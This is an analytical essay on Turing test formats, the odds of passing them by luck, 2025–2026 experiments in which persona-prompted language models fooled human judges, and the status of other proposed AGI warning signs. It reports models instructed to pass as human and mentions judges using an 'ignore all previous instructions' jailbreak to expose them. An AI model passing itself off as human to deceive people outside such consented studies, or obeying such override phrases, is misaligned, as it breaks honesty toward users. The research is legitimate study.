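*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses archived rules to work out what a silver medal would have required in 2018. By then AISB, a society for AI research, ran the contest in two stages. In the first, programs answered twenty fixed questions with no follow-up, and the organisers scored each answer. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) records that stage for eleven programs. One of them, Aidan, replied "really, tell me more" when asked whether it consented to a recording, and scored zero. The LessWrong post speculates that a suitably fine-tuned GPT-4 would be indistinguishable from a person on such questions.

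The finals were much harder. Four judges, four programs and four confederates took part in four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one program and one confederate by instant message for 25 minutes, then decided which was the program. A program that met every judge once had to fool two of the four to win silver. Mitsuku, a program by Steve Worswick, won bronze, but after reading its transcripts the writer was convinced that it had been far from winning silver.

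The writer had tried Human or Not, a website where people chat briefly with a stranger and guess whether it is a machine. Two minutes were usually enough for even an unpractised judge to tell, unless a human was pretending to be a bot. Loebner finalists, by contrast, faced 100 minutes with experts. The writer thought the adversarial format mattered even more, because a judge who finds a weak point can direct all further questions at it. A program also has to hide some of its abilities, since knowing the exact population of Norway, for example, would make it sound like a machine. The writer expected that fine-tuning, or perhaps careful prompting, could deal with this last problem.

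*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* is persuasive about expert judges, but the figure of 100 minutes, which is the total for all four judges, makes the test sound longer than it was. Each judge had only 25 minutes to split between two players, or about twelve and a half minutes with the program if the judge divided the time equally. Two judges were enough for silver, so a program could fail completely with the other two. The comparison with Human or Not also rests on one person's experience of early 2023 chatbots.

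### How often would a perfect imitator win?

The same writer noticed that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance, and didn't know how the organisers allowed for it. If a judge can't tell the program from the confederate, the judge has to guess, and is fooled with probability 1/2. Four such judges can produce sixteen equally likely combinations of right and wrong guesses. The program fools nobody in one of them, exactly one judge in four, and two or more judges in the remaining eleven, which would win the medal. A perfect imitator therefore wins silver with probability 11/16, or 69 per cent.

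More generally, if a program fools each judge with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of fooling at least two out of four is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>4</sup> − 4*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>3</sup>.

A bot that fools each judge 20 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of winning the medal. A perfect imitator's chance is less than four times as high, so a single medal would be weak evidence that judges could no longer tell the bot from a human.

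Repeated attempts weaken the test further. If the poor bot entered five annual contests, it would have a 63 per cent chance of winning at least once. If all four finalists in one contest were that good, the chance that at least one of them won would be 55 per cent. The answer to a forecasting question about the first pass therefore depends partly on luck, and a lucky pass is likely to come earlier if people run more tests. No program ever won the medal, which suggests that the real finalists fooled far fewer than one judge in five.

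Metaculus's question on weakly general AI guards against luck by requiring a system that can "reliably pass" a silver-type test, but this may set the bar too high. If "reliably" means winning nine contests out of ten under the 2018 rules, the formula gives a *p* of about 68 per cent, so the judge would have to pick the machine as the human in about two pairings out of three. The machine would have to seem more human than the people it was up against, not just indistinguishable from them. That could happen if the confederates were dull or, like Clay, suspiciously well informed, but it is very unlikely to be the intended standard.

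Using many more judges and setting the pass mark a little below half would establish reliability better. The table gives the chance of passing under three rules, again assuming that the judges decide independently.

| Chance of fooling each judge | Fool 2 of 4 judges | Fool 10 of 20 | Fool 40 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 35% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% (perfect imitator) | 69% | 59% | 98% |
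| 70% | 92% | 98% | over 99% |

With twenty judges, the poor bot would almost never pass. The perfect imitator would also pass slightly less often, because its expected score is exactly the mark of one half, and with a large panel it is about as likely to fall just below the mark as to reach it. With 100 judges and a mark of 40, the perfect imitator almost always passes, while a program that fools 30 per cent of judges, the rate in Turing's forecast for the five-minute game, almost always fails.

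Real judges' verdicts may not be independent. One clever evasion could fool all of them, and one odd confederate could spoil several comparisons. A panel of four would then provide even less evidence than these figures suggest.

### Forecasting a medal that nobody awards

In 2019 the contest moved from Bletchley Park to Swansea University, members of the public replaced the panel of judges, and no human competitors took part, according to the BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human*. An organiser had told entrants, in *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), that the prize would become a regular part of an annual exhibition. AISB (2019) reported more than 300 visitors and a fourth consecutive win for Mitsuku. Without human competitors, the contest could not test whether judges were able to tell a program from a person, and it did not run again.

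The 2018 finals were therefore the last chance to win a silver medal in the traditional way, and they ended before Metaculus users began forecasting the lag in May 2020.

The ambiguous question about the date of a silver medal opened on 24 September 2021 and was due to run until March 2025, but Metaculus resolved it after only 33 days, on 27 October 2021.

The question "Will the 'silver' Turing Test be passed by 2026?" could remain open after the contest ended because, like the lag question, it is about passing the test rather than winning the medal. Without the contest, Metaculus had to rely on an equivalent test to resolve it.

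The words "of the type" in the criterion for weakly general AI allow such substitutes but don't specify the number of judges, their expertise or the length of the conversation. In the LessWrong post, the criterion is taken to mean the traditional format with judges. One reader could reasonably accept five-minute chats with members of the public while another could insist on 25-minute sessions with experts, and machines might pass the first test years before the second.

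### Two longer tests with written rules

Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor avoided much of this vagueness in their bet, in which Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029 and Kapor predicted that none would. Under the rules, set out in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, a committee of three chooses the judges. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, are two of its members and together choose the third. Each of the three judges interviews one computer and three human "foils", the bet's word for confederates, for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils must be strangers to the judges and must not have enhanced their intelligence with machines. Both the foils and the computer may invent their life histories.

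To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the foils.

Matthew Barnett, who had turned this bet into a Metaculus question, later wrote a stricter test. On 19 July 2022 Metaculus opened his question on when an AI will first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours of communication with the judges. "Informed" means that every judge and every confederate has an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" has the same meaning as in Samotsvety's test.

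| | Silver test (2018 finals) | Kurzweil and Kapor bet | Long, informed, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 25 minutes for each pair of one program and one human | Two hours for each candidate with each judge | At least two consecutive hours |
| **Judges** | Four | Three, chosen by the bet's committee | Any number, all experts on current AI |
| **Confederates** | Four, one in each pairing | Three, unknown to the judges | Any number, all experts on current AI |
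| **Medium** | Text | Text | Any, provided it allows natural language |
| **Pass mark** | Fool at least half the judges | Fool two of the three judges and rank at least level with two of the three foils | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the confederates |

If a silver judge divides the 25 minutes equally between the computer and the human, a judge in the bet has nearly ten times as long with the computer. Barnett's test also uses expert judges and confederates, so a confederate would know which questions current systems handle badly and could make a point of answering them well.

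Barnett's test has the most lenient pass mark. A judge who can't tell the AI from the five human confederates will rank it last only one time in six. Otherwise the AI beats at least one confederate, which is all it needs to pass with that judge. With four such judges, a perfect imitator would pass Barnett's test 98 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the silver Turing test. Barnett's test is hard because of its length and its experts, and luck plays little part in the result.

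Luck matters more in the bet. A perfect imitator is no more likely than any of the foils to finish in the top half of the ranking, so it has about an even chance of meeting the second condition, or somewhat better because ties count in its favour. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the computer must win.

Both could record a pass late. Barnett's question dates a pass from when a credible report is published, so a laboratory that ran the test privately could delay the recorded date by not publishing the result. In the bet, whoever calls for a session before the final one in 2029 must usually find the money for it, and the Long Now Foundation, which administers the wager, need not hold more than two of these early sessions. A computer that could already pass might therefore have to wait until 2029 to be tested.

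## Has a limited Turing test already been passed?

Since 2025, language models have fooled more than half of the judges in text conversations, enough to meet the silver test's pass mark. But the conversations were shorter than in the Loebner finals and the judges were not experts, so people can reasonably disagree about whether any machine has passed the silver test. A much weaker claim from 2014 shows how easy it is to pass under a lenient rule.

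### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading ran a Turing test contest at the Royal Society in London. *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (University of Reading, 2014) announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had become the first program to pass the test. Each of the thirty judges played five rounds, one with each of five programs. In each round, the judge typed to a program and a person at the same time for five minutes. To pass, a program had to fool more than 30 per cent of the judges. Goostman fooled ten, the minimum needed to pass.

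The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, said the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. Judges could attribute odd or ignorant answers to the boy's age or his English.

Kevin Warwick, a visiting professor at Reading, expected people to object that other programs had already passed. He replied that this contest had involved more simultaneous comparisons than any before it, an independent adjudicator and no restrictions on topic. These were real strengths, and the 1991 Loebner contest had restricted topics, but the pass mark was the problem. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, point out that the organisers had mistaken Turing's prediction for a rule. The Conversation's *A computer beating humans and passing Turing's test wasn't a fair fight* contrasts the pass mark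 with Turing's own comparison between the machine and a human in its place.

The result was also partly due to luck. According to the blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, the program had fooled 25 per cent of judges in 2008 and 29.17 per cent in 2012. If it had not improved since 2012, it would still have had about a 37 per cent chance of fooling ten or more judges out of thirty.

Critics responded within days. By 10 June, Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) had relayed a list of flaws, and New Atlas (2014) had reworded its story because of the controversy. The NESS's *Turing Test 2014* (2014), posted the same day, dismissed the test as "more of a gimmick". The university later corrected its description of Goostman from a "supercomputer" to a computer program.

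Anyone who treated a pass under the 30 per cent rule as an early warning of AGI would have had a false alarm, since AGI did not follow within five years. Critics could expose the false alarm quickly because the organisers had published the pass mark and described the character Goostman played. Goostman would have failed under the silver rule, which would have required it to fool fifteen judges.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

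Much stronger evidence came in March 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), adds a longer experiment.

Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had already tried an easier format in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, where each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and ELIZA, a 1960s program, 22 per cent. A judge in this format can go wrong simply by assuming that everyone is human. In the three-party format, the judge knows that exactly one of the two partners is human and can compare them directly.

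For the three-party experiments, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight games, four as judge and four as confederate. The judge had two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and the other to an AI, and sent the first message in each. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and a short delay made the AI's typing speed more plausible. After at most five minutes, the judge decided which partner was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median conversation had eight messages, so a judge typically sent each partner only about four messages before deciding.

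The AI players were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA. Before each conversation, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa one of two sets of written instructions, called prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also included recent news and facts that the human participants would know, such as their payment or course schedule. The persona prompt added instructions to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and these two models after a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models.

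The table shows how often judges chose the AI as the human, with the number of games in brackets. It includes the later 15-minute experiment, which used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

| AI player | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% (150) |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | 56% (151) |
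| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | – |
| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | 17% (95) |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | – |

In the five-minute games, judges across both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73 per cent of the time and LLaMa with the persona 56 per cent. The undergraduates were harder to fool, perhaps because they could ask about campus life and the latest slang, but they still usually picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

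A rate near 50 per cent is ambiguous, because judges clicking at random would produce it whatever the machine did. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Judges took it for the human in only 23 per cent of the five-minute games, far less often than random clicking would imply. Some judges may still have been guessing. If all the others spotted ELIZA, the 23 per cent rate would mean that nearly half were guessing. But guessing moves every score towards 50 per cent, so it can't explain a score of 73 per cent.

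Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36 per cent, and its lead over ELIZA was not statistically significant in either group. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how.

Temtsin and colleagues see a resemblance to Goostman. The prompt in the earlier two-party tests told the model to be young and "kind of sassy", to admit to not knowing much and to be bad at maths, which gave judges reasons to excuse poor answers. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that superficial tricks alone can't succeed in a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. This reply is mostly convincing. Loebner contestants could also give their programs a character, so a persona doesn't disqualify a machine from passing the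 silver test. But half of the real people are easy to beat if those people make little effort, and nobody paid the confederates extra to be convincing.

The judges rarely asked the kind of questions Turing imagined. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The few judges who typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling their partner to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate. When judges explained their choices, they most often cited linguistic style, and one of the most reliable reasons for judging a partner human was that the partner didn't know something.

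### Can a machine seem too human?

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games, so they were right in only 27 per cent, which is worse than chance. In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue that an accuracy below 50 per cent means the experimenters made a mistake. They reason that a machine cannot be more human than a human, so even a perfect imitation would only leave the judge guessing.

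They made this argument about the two-party test of GPT-4, but they also suggest possible problems with the three-party test. Participants switched between the roles of judge and confederate and read the instructions for both together, which could have confused them. They took no quiz to check their understanding and received no bonus for correct answers. Accuracy also fell as participants played more games, although practice should have improved it. In the published data, the number of games played had a significant effect only among the Prolific participants.

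Jones and Bergen have a different explanation. Judges can't observe humanness directly, so they compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and AIs behave. An AI can fit a judge's idea of a human better than a particular person does, just as one person can seem more typically human than another. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen suggest that the confederates might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

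A score above 50 per cent is possible without any error in the experiment, but it is not evidence of a perfect imitation. A judge who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73 per cent of the time, so the conversations contained a usable difference between the model and the humans, but judges drew the wrong conclusion from it. They received no feedback after each game, and with feedback they might have learned to recognise the persona. A score of 73 per cent still passes under the silver rule, but it could be fragile as a canary because it depends on mistaken expectations that people can correct.

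### Longer and harder tests

Five minutes split between two partners is very little time. In Jones and Bergen's follow-up, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, each lasting the full 15 minutes. The median conversation grew from eight messages to 22. Judges got better at spotting ELIZA but still chose GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. LLaMa's figure was not significantly different from chance, and GPT-5's was only just above it.

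Temtsin and colleagues note that the leading model's margin was narrower than in the five-minute games, and ask whether it would disappear in a longer test. Because GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5, either the extra time or the change of model could explain the narrower margin. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMa, whose rate among Prolific participants fell from 65 to 56 per cent when the time tripled, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Extra time may have helped judges somewhat, but neither model fell below half.

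Rahimov and colleagues tested whether better conditions for the judges would change the result. In the simple version, people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, chatted for two minutes with one partner, always an AI, and decided whether it was a human or an AI. In the enhanced version, judges talked to an AI and a human side by side for five minutes. Each participant served only as a judge or as the human partner and had to pass a quiz on the instructions. If the judge was right, both earned a 50-cent bonus, which doubled their pay.

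When a prompt told the model to act human, 18 of 41 judges (44 per cent) identified the AI in the simple version of the test, compared with 22 of 31 (71 per cent) in the enhanced version. Without that prompt, accuracy was 68 per cent in the simple version and 93 per cent in the enhanced one. The enhanced version changed the format, length and incentives together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, was also tiny, with about one four-hundredth as many parameters as the LLaMa model that Jones and Bergen used. These results are good evidence that test conditions matter, but they don't show that GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 would fail under the same conditions.

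Temtsin and colleagues ran the strictest of these experiments, following Turing's 1950 description as closely as possible. They recruited participants at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, let each take part only once, and set no time limit. They kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the games with a computer, because Turing had said the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. They also ran the original game between a man and a woman, as Copeland's reading of the scoring requires. After exclusions, 37 games of each kind remained.

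Only one participant in the 37 computer games mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. Both kinds of game typically lasted more than five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that a model has passed the test are premature and that short time limits may explain the earlier successes.

GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed their test, but this is little evidence about the models that passed. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, GPT-4o, also an older OpenAI model, won only 21 per cent of the time with the basic prompt, so a GPT-4 model could do badly even when time was short. The 15-minute games, which Temtsin and colleagues discuss in the August 2026 version of their paper, weaken the idea that time pressure explains everything. An untimed test of a newer model with a good persona would be much more informative.

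Another failure came from a much smaller test. Rahimov and colleagues report that Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games of about seven minutes each over WhatsApp, and judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. By guessing, they would get nine or more right only about 1 per cent of the time, so they could probably tell the model from a person. But ten games are too few to measure how often the model would fool people, and this model was also an early one.

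*Human or Not?*, the online game with two-minute chats, is at the other extreme. About 1.5 million people played it in 2023, and they recognised AI partners only about 60 per cent of the time. These numbers are impressive, but players could pretend to be bots, whereas the human in Turing's test had no reason to under his rules.

In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems. The six tasks included conversation, image captioning and colour estimation. They describe the gap between humans and AI as narrowing, a more cautious conclusion than Jones and Bergen's but one that covers a much wider range of abilities.

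A spoken Turing test is harder than a text one because the machine also has to handle timing, tone and interruptions. The journalist Rob Toews predicted in *Forbes* that an AI system would pass one in 2025. A prediction market on his forecast, *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech*, resolved "No" that December. The market followed Toews's own judgement, so the result does not mean that a system took the test and failed. It also has no bearing on the silver test, which uses text only.

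### How close is this to silver?

The 15-minute experiment best matches the silver test because its conversations were the longest in which models passed, and it compared the models directly with humans.

| Condition | Silver test (2018 finals) | Jones and Bergen's 15-minute test |
|---|---|---|
| **Medium** | Text | Text |
| **Topics and tactics** | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| **Comparison** | One program against one human | One program against one human |
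| **Time for each pair** | 25 minutes | 15 minutes |
| **Judges** | Four experts | Paid online participants |
| **Pass mark or result** | Fool at least half the judges | GPT-5 fooled 59%, LLaMa 56% |

The missing ten minutes probably make little difference, since going from five minutes to 15 had only a modest effect on LLaMa. The experiment was far more demanding than a Loebner final in one respect, because a program could win silver there by getting lucky with two judges. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games, which is hard to attribute to luck.

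The judges are a more serious difference. Jones and Bergen found that people who said they knew more about language models, or who used chatbots more often, were no better at spotting the AI. But using a chatbot every day doesn't necessarily give someone experience in exposing one. Judges were most accurate when they sent strange messages or tried jailbreaks. An expert would probably try these tactics at once, but few of these judges did. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, offering incentives and letting judges practise with feedback.

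Under the old rules, expert judges could identify a language model correctly most of the time and it would still be likely to win the silver medal within a few years. If GPT-5 fooled each of four judges with a probability of 59 per cent, it would win silver 81 per cent of the time. If experts cut that probability to 29 per cent, the rate at which the tiny Llama model fooled judges in Rahimov and colleagues' enhanced version, the model would still win one contest in three and have about a 70 per cent chance of winning at least one of three contests.

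Metaculus's criterion for weakly general AI is harder to meet because it requires an AI to pass "reliably". GPT-4.5's 73 per cent in the five-minute games is above the roughly 68 per cent needed to win nine contests out of ten, but GPT-5's 59 per cent in the longer games is below it.

Forecasters who want a stricter test have good reason not to count any of these results. On *AGI When?*, a prediction market whose criteria require a test of at least two hours, one trader noted that Jones and Bergen's first games lasted only five minutes. The trader still took the result as strong evidence that AI could already pass the full test or would very soon. Metaculus users seem to have been less impressed. In a copy of the Metaculus page from October 2025, about half a year after the preprint, their median date for a long, informed, adversarial test was still May 2029, with quartiles of November 2026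 and October 2033.

The case for counting a silver pass is stronger than the case against if the judges may be ordinary people. Turing specified an average interrogator, and Metaculus's criterion doesn't specify the judges' expertise. On that reading, the pass dates from March 2025, or from May 2026 if we require peer review and conversations longer than five minutes. If "silver" means the actual conditions of the 2018 finals, a pass is likely but unproven, because these experiments did not test GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 with expert judges.

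### What did Metaculus decide?

Metaculus hosted the question "Will the 'silver' Turing Test be passed by 2026?" A copy of the page from December 2024 shows a combined probability of 60 per cent, with a range of 40 to 75 per cent. By then, the question had closed to new predictions and was awaiting resolution. We found no record of how Metaculus resolved it.

The 60 per cent figure predates Jones and Bergen's three-party experiments, so it doesn't reflect forecasters' views of them. If "by 2026" means before 1 January 2026, the five-minute results came in time but the journal version with the 15-minute results did not. Metaculus would then have had to decide whether five minutes with an undergraduate or a Prolific worker counted as a silver-type test. It could have resolved the question as "Ambiguous", as it had its question about the Loebner medal.

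The lag question was still open in October 2025. This doesn't show whether Metaculus thought a machine had passed the test, because the question would stay open until AGI arrived even if one had.

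## What has happened to the other proposed canaries?

AI has progressed unevenly on Etzioni's other canaries. Language models solved the standard Winograd schemas, the puzzles his trophy question is based on, before his article appeared. Driverless cars now carry paying passengers and injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. AI systems also do part of a doctor's job and a growing part of an AI researcher's. But AI does not yet meet the conditions Etzioni set in 2020 for driving, medicine or AI research.

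### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas, which a program couldn't pass by being evasive, as an alternative to the Turing test. Each schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences. In Etzioni's example, the trophy doesn't fit into the carry-on "because it is too large". If "small" replaces "large", "it" means the carry-on instead of the trophy. A program can't use grammar to work out what "it" means, because both sentences have the same structure.

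A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, so researchers can test it on a schema without designing it for the task. A researcher replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the carry-on" and counts the more probable version as the model's answer. Roughly this method produced the 71 per cent that impressed one of Kokotajlo's readers in 2020.

That figure was already out of date. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues collected about 44,000 similar problems from online workers and trained a language model on them. The model answered 90 per cent of the original schemas correctly. The team worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which Etzioni headed, so his own institute had nearly solved the kind of puzzle he used to illustrate the limits of AI. But he was testing Alexa, a product that people had at home, and his canary required a substantive dialogue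 rather than a correct pronoun.

Researchers did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. Some schemas can be solved by word association. In "the lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can identify "they" as the lions if it has seen "predators" more often near "lions" than near "zebras". Sakaguchi and colleagues filtered many such problems out of their own collection, on which the best model scored 79 per cent and people scored 94.

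*Back to Square One* (Elazar et al., 2021) changed the scoring so that a model got credit only for answering both sentences of a pair correctly. A model that always chose the trophy would get half the sentences right but none of the pairs. Under this rule, popular models with no training on schemas did no better than guessing. By the time *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis et al., 2022) was published, the field accepted that machines had beaten the test and that beating it was poor evidence of common sense.

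Winograd schemas were therefore a false alarm, at least for anyone who expected AGI within five years. They failed because their fixed format let developers train for the test, as Kokotajlo's reader had feared.

### Self-driving cars

Etzioni was happy for companies to deploy limited self-driving cars once they reduced accidents, but his canary required human-level driving even in situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. In October 2020 he told Stanford HAI that fully autonomous vehicles were "further away than we think".

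In February 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its own researchers produced the most detailed safety comparison. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crashes Waymo's cars had over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel to those of human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

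These differences are large and were published in a peer-reviewed journal, though results from an independent team would be more reassuring. They don't yet cover deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect average drivers to have less than one death over the distance studied.

The cars do worse in Etzioni's unusual situations. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at the junctions and blocked traffic. That month Waymo also recalled its software because cars in Austin had driven past stopped school buses. Human drivers pass school buses illegally too, but most know what to do when a traffic light is out. Waymo also chooses where its cars operate and employs remote staff to give advice when a car's software has trouble choosing how to proceed.

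Waymo's cars are safer than people where they drive, but they can't yet drive everywhere that a person with a licence can. On Etzioni's wording, this canary hasn't fallen. His wording may be part of the problem, since "human-level" implies that machines and people find the same things difficult. In 2020, Etchemendy worried that a jury shown a recording of a mistake that an attentive driver would have avoided might ignore statistics showing that the technology was much safer overall. Someone deciding whether this canary has fallen must also choose whether to judge the cars by their overall safety record or by such mistakes.

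### AI doctors

Etzioni's AI doctor had to come close to a human one across a wide range of tasks, even in circumstances that nobody had anticipated.

The best evidence on interviewing comes from Google's AMIE, a language model trained for diagnostic conversation. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in 159 scenarios. The actors consulted AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE diagnosed more accurately than the physicians. Specialist physicians rated AMIE better on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26.

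The result is impressive, but the conditions suited the machine. Doctors seldom work by text chat, and those in the study could not examine anyone. The actors playing patients had also studied their cases, which real patients have not.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. The language models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than a control group using whatever they would normally use at home. Many participants left out information that the models needed, and drawing out such information is a large part of taking a medical history. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions.

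In clinics, AI has mostly been used to check clinicians' work. Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, had built to warn clinicians of possible errors during a visit. Across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. This is arguably more useful than beating doctors in a simulation, but a clinician still saw every patient and made every decision, so the tool was not an AI doctor.

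None of these studies tested the breadth Etzioni asked for. A doctor also examines patients, follows them for months, argues with colleagues about what to do and takes responsibility for the outcome. AI has made the most progress on the diagnostic conversation, which is the part of the job closest to a Turing test.

### Programs that formulate their own learning problems

Etchemendy thought this was the best of the canaries. In 2020 Etzioni thought it was nowhere near dying. Kokotajlo objected to the comparison with baby penguins because OpenAI had given GPT-2 much of the internet to read with relatively little spoon-feeding. But in *Response to Oren Etzioni* he agreed that the canary probably wouldn't die within ten years.

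Six years later, the leading laboratories say that AI does a substantial part of their research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled researcher a few days. Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, an estimate of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". According to the company's September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, that share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

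Both companies measured themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's intern receives problems that people have already defined, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Anthropic's index comes closer to Etzioni's canary, but people still supervise the work that Claude leads.

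An experiment outside the laboratories was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A rerun of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases can't establish a failure rate. The agents failed at an easier task than the one Etzioni described, because people had already chosen the questions.

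The most informative outside check comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

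METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If these figures are right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, because the employees had put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,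 so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to.

Even if the doubling is right, it measures something different from Etzioni's canary. A laboratory could double its pace with excellent assistants that never chose a problem. METR found roughly this, with people still in control and using the models mainly as research assistants. However, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, read the report similarly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

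Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* recounts that in September the sceptical writer Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short chunks of research, and that overall progress had not yet sped up. The first point is compatible with METR's findings. The second looks weaker now, but Naam could not have seen the scores of unreleased models. METR's estimate of the speed-up was higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 times because METR included those scores. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the size of the acceleration surprised many people, including METR's team.

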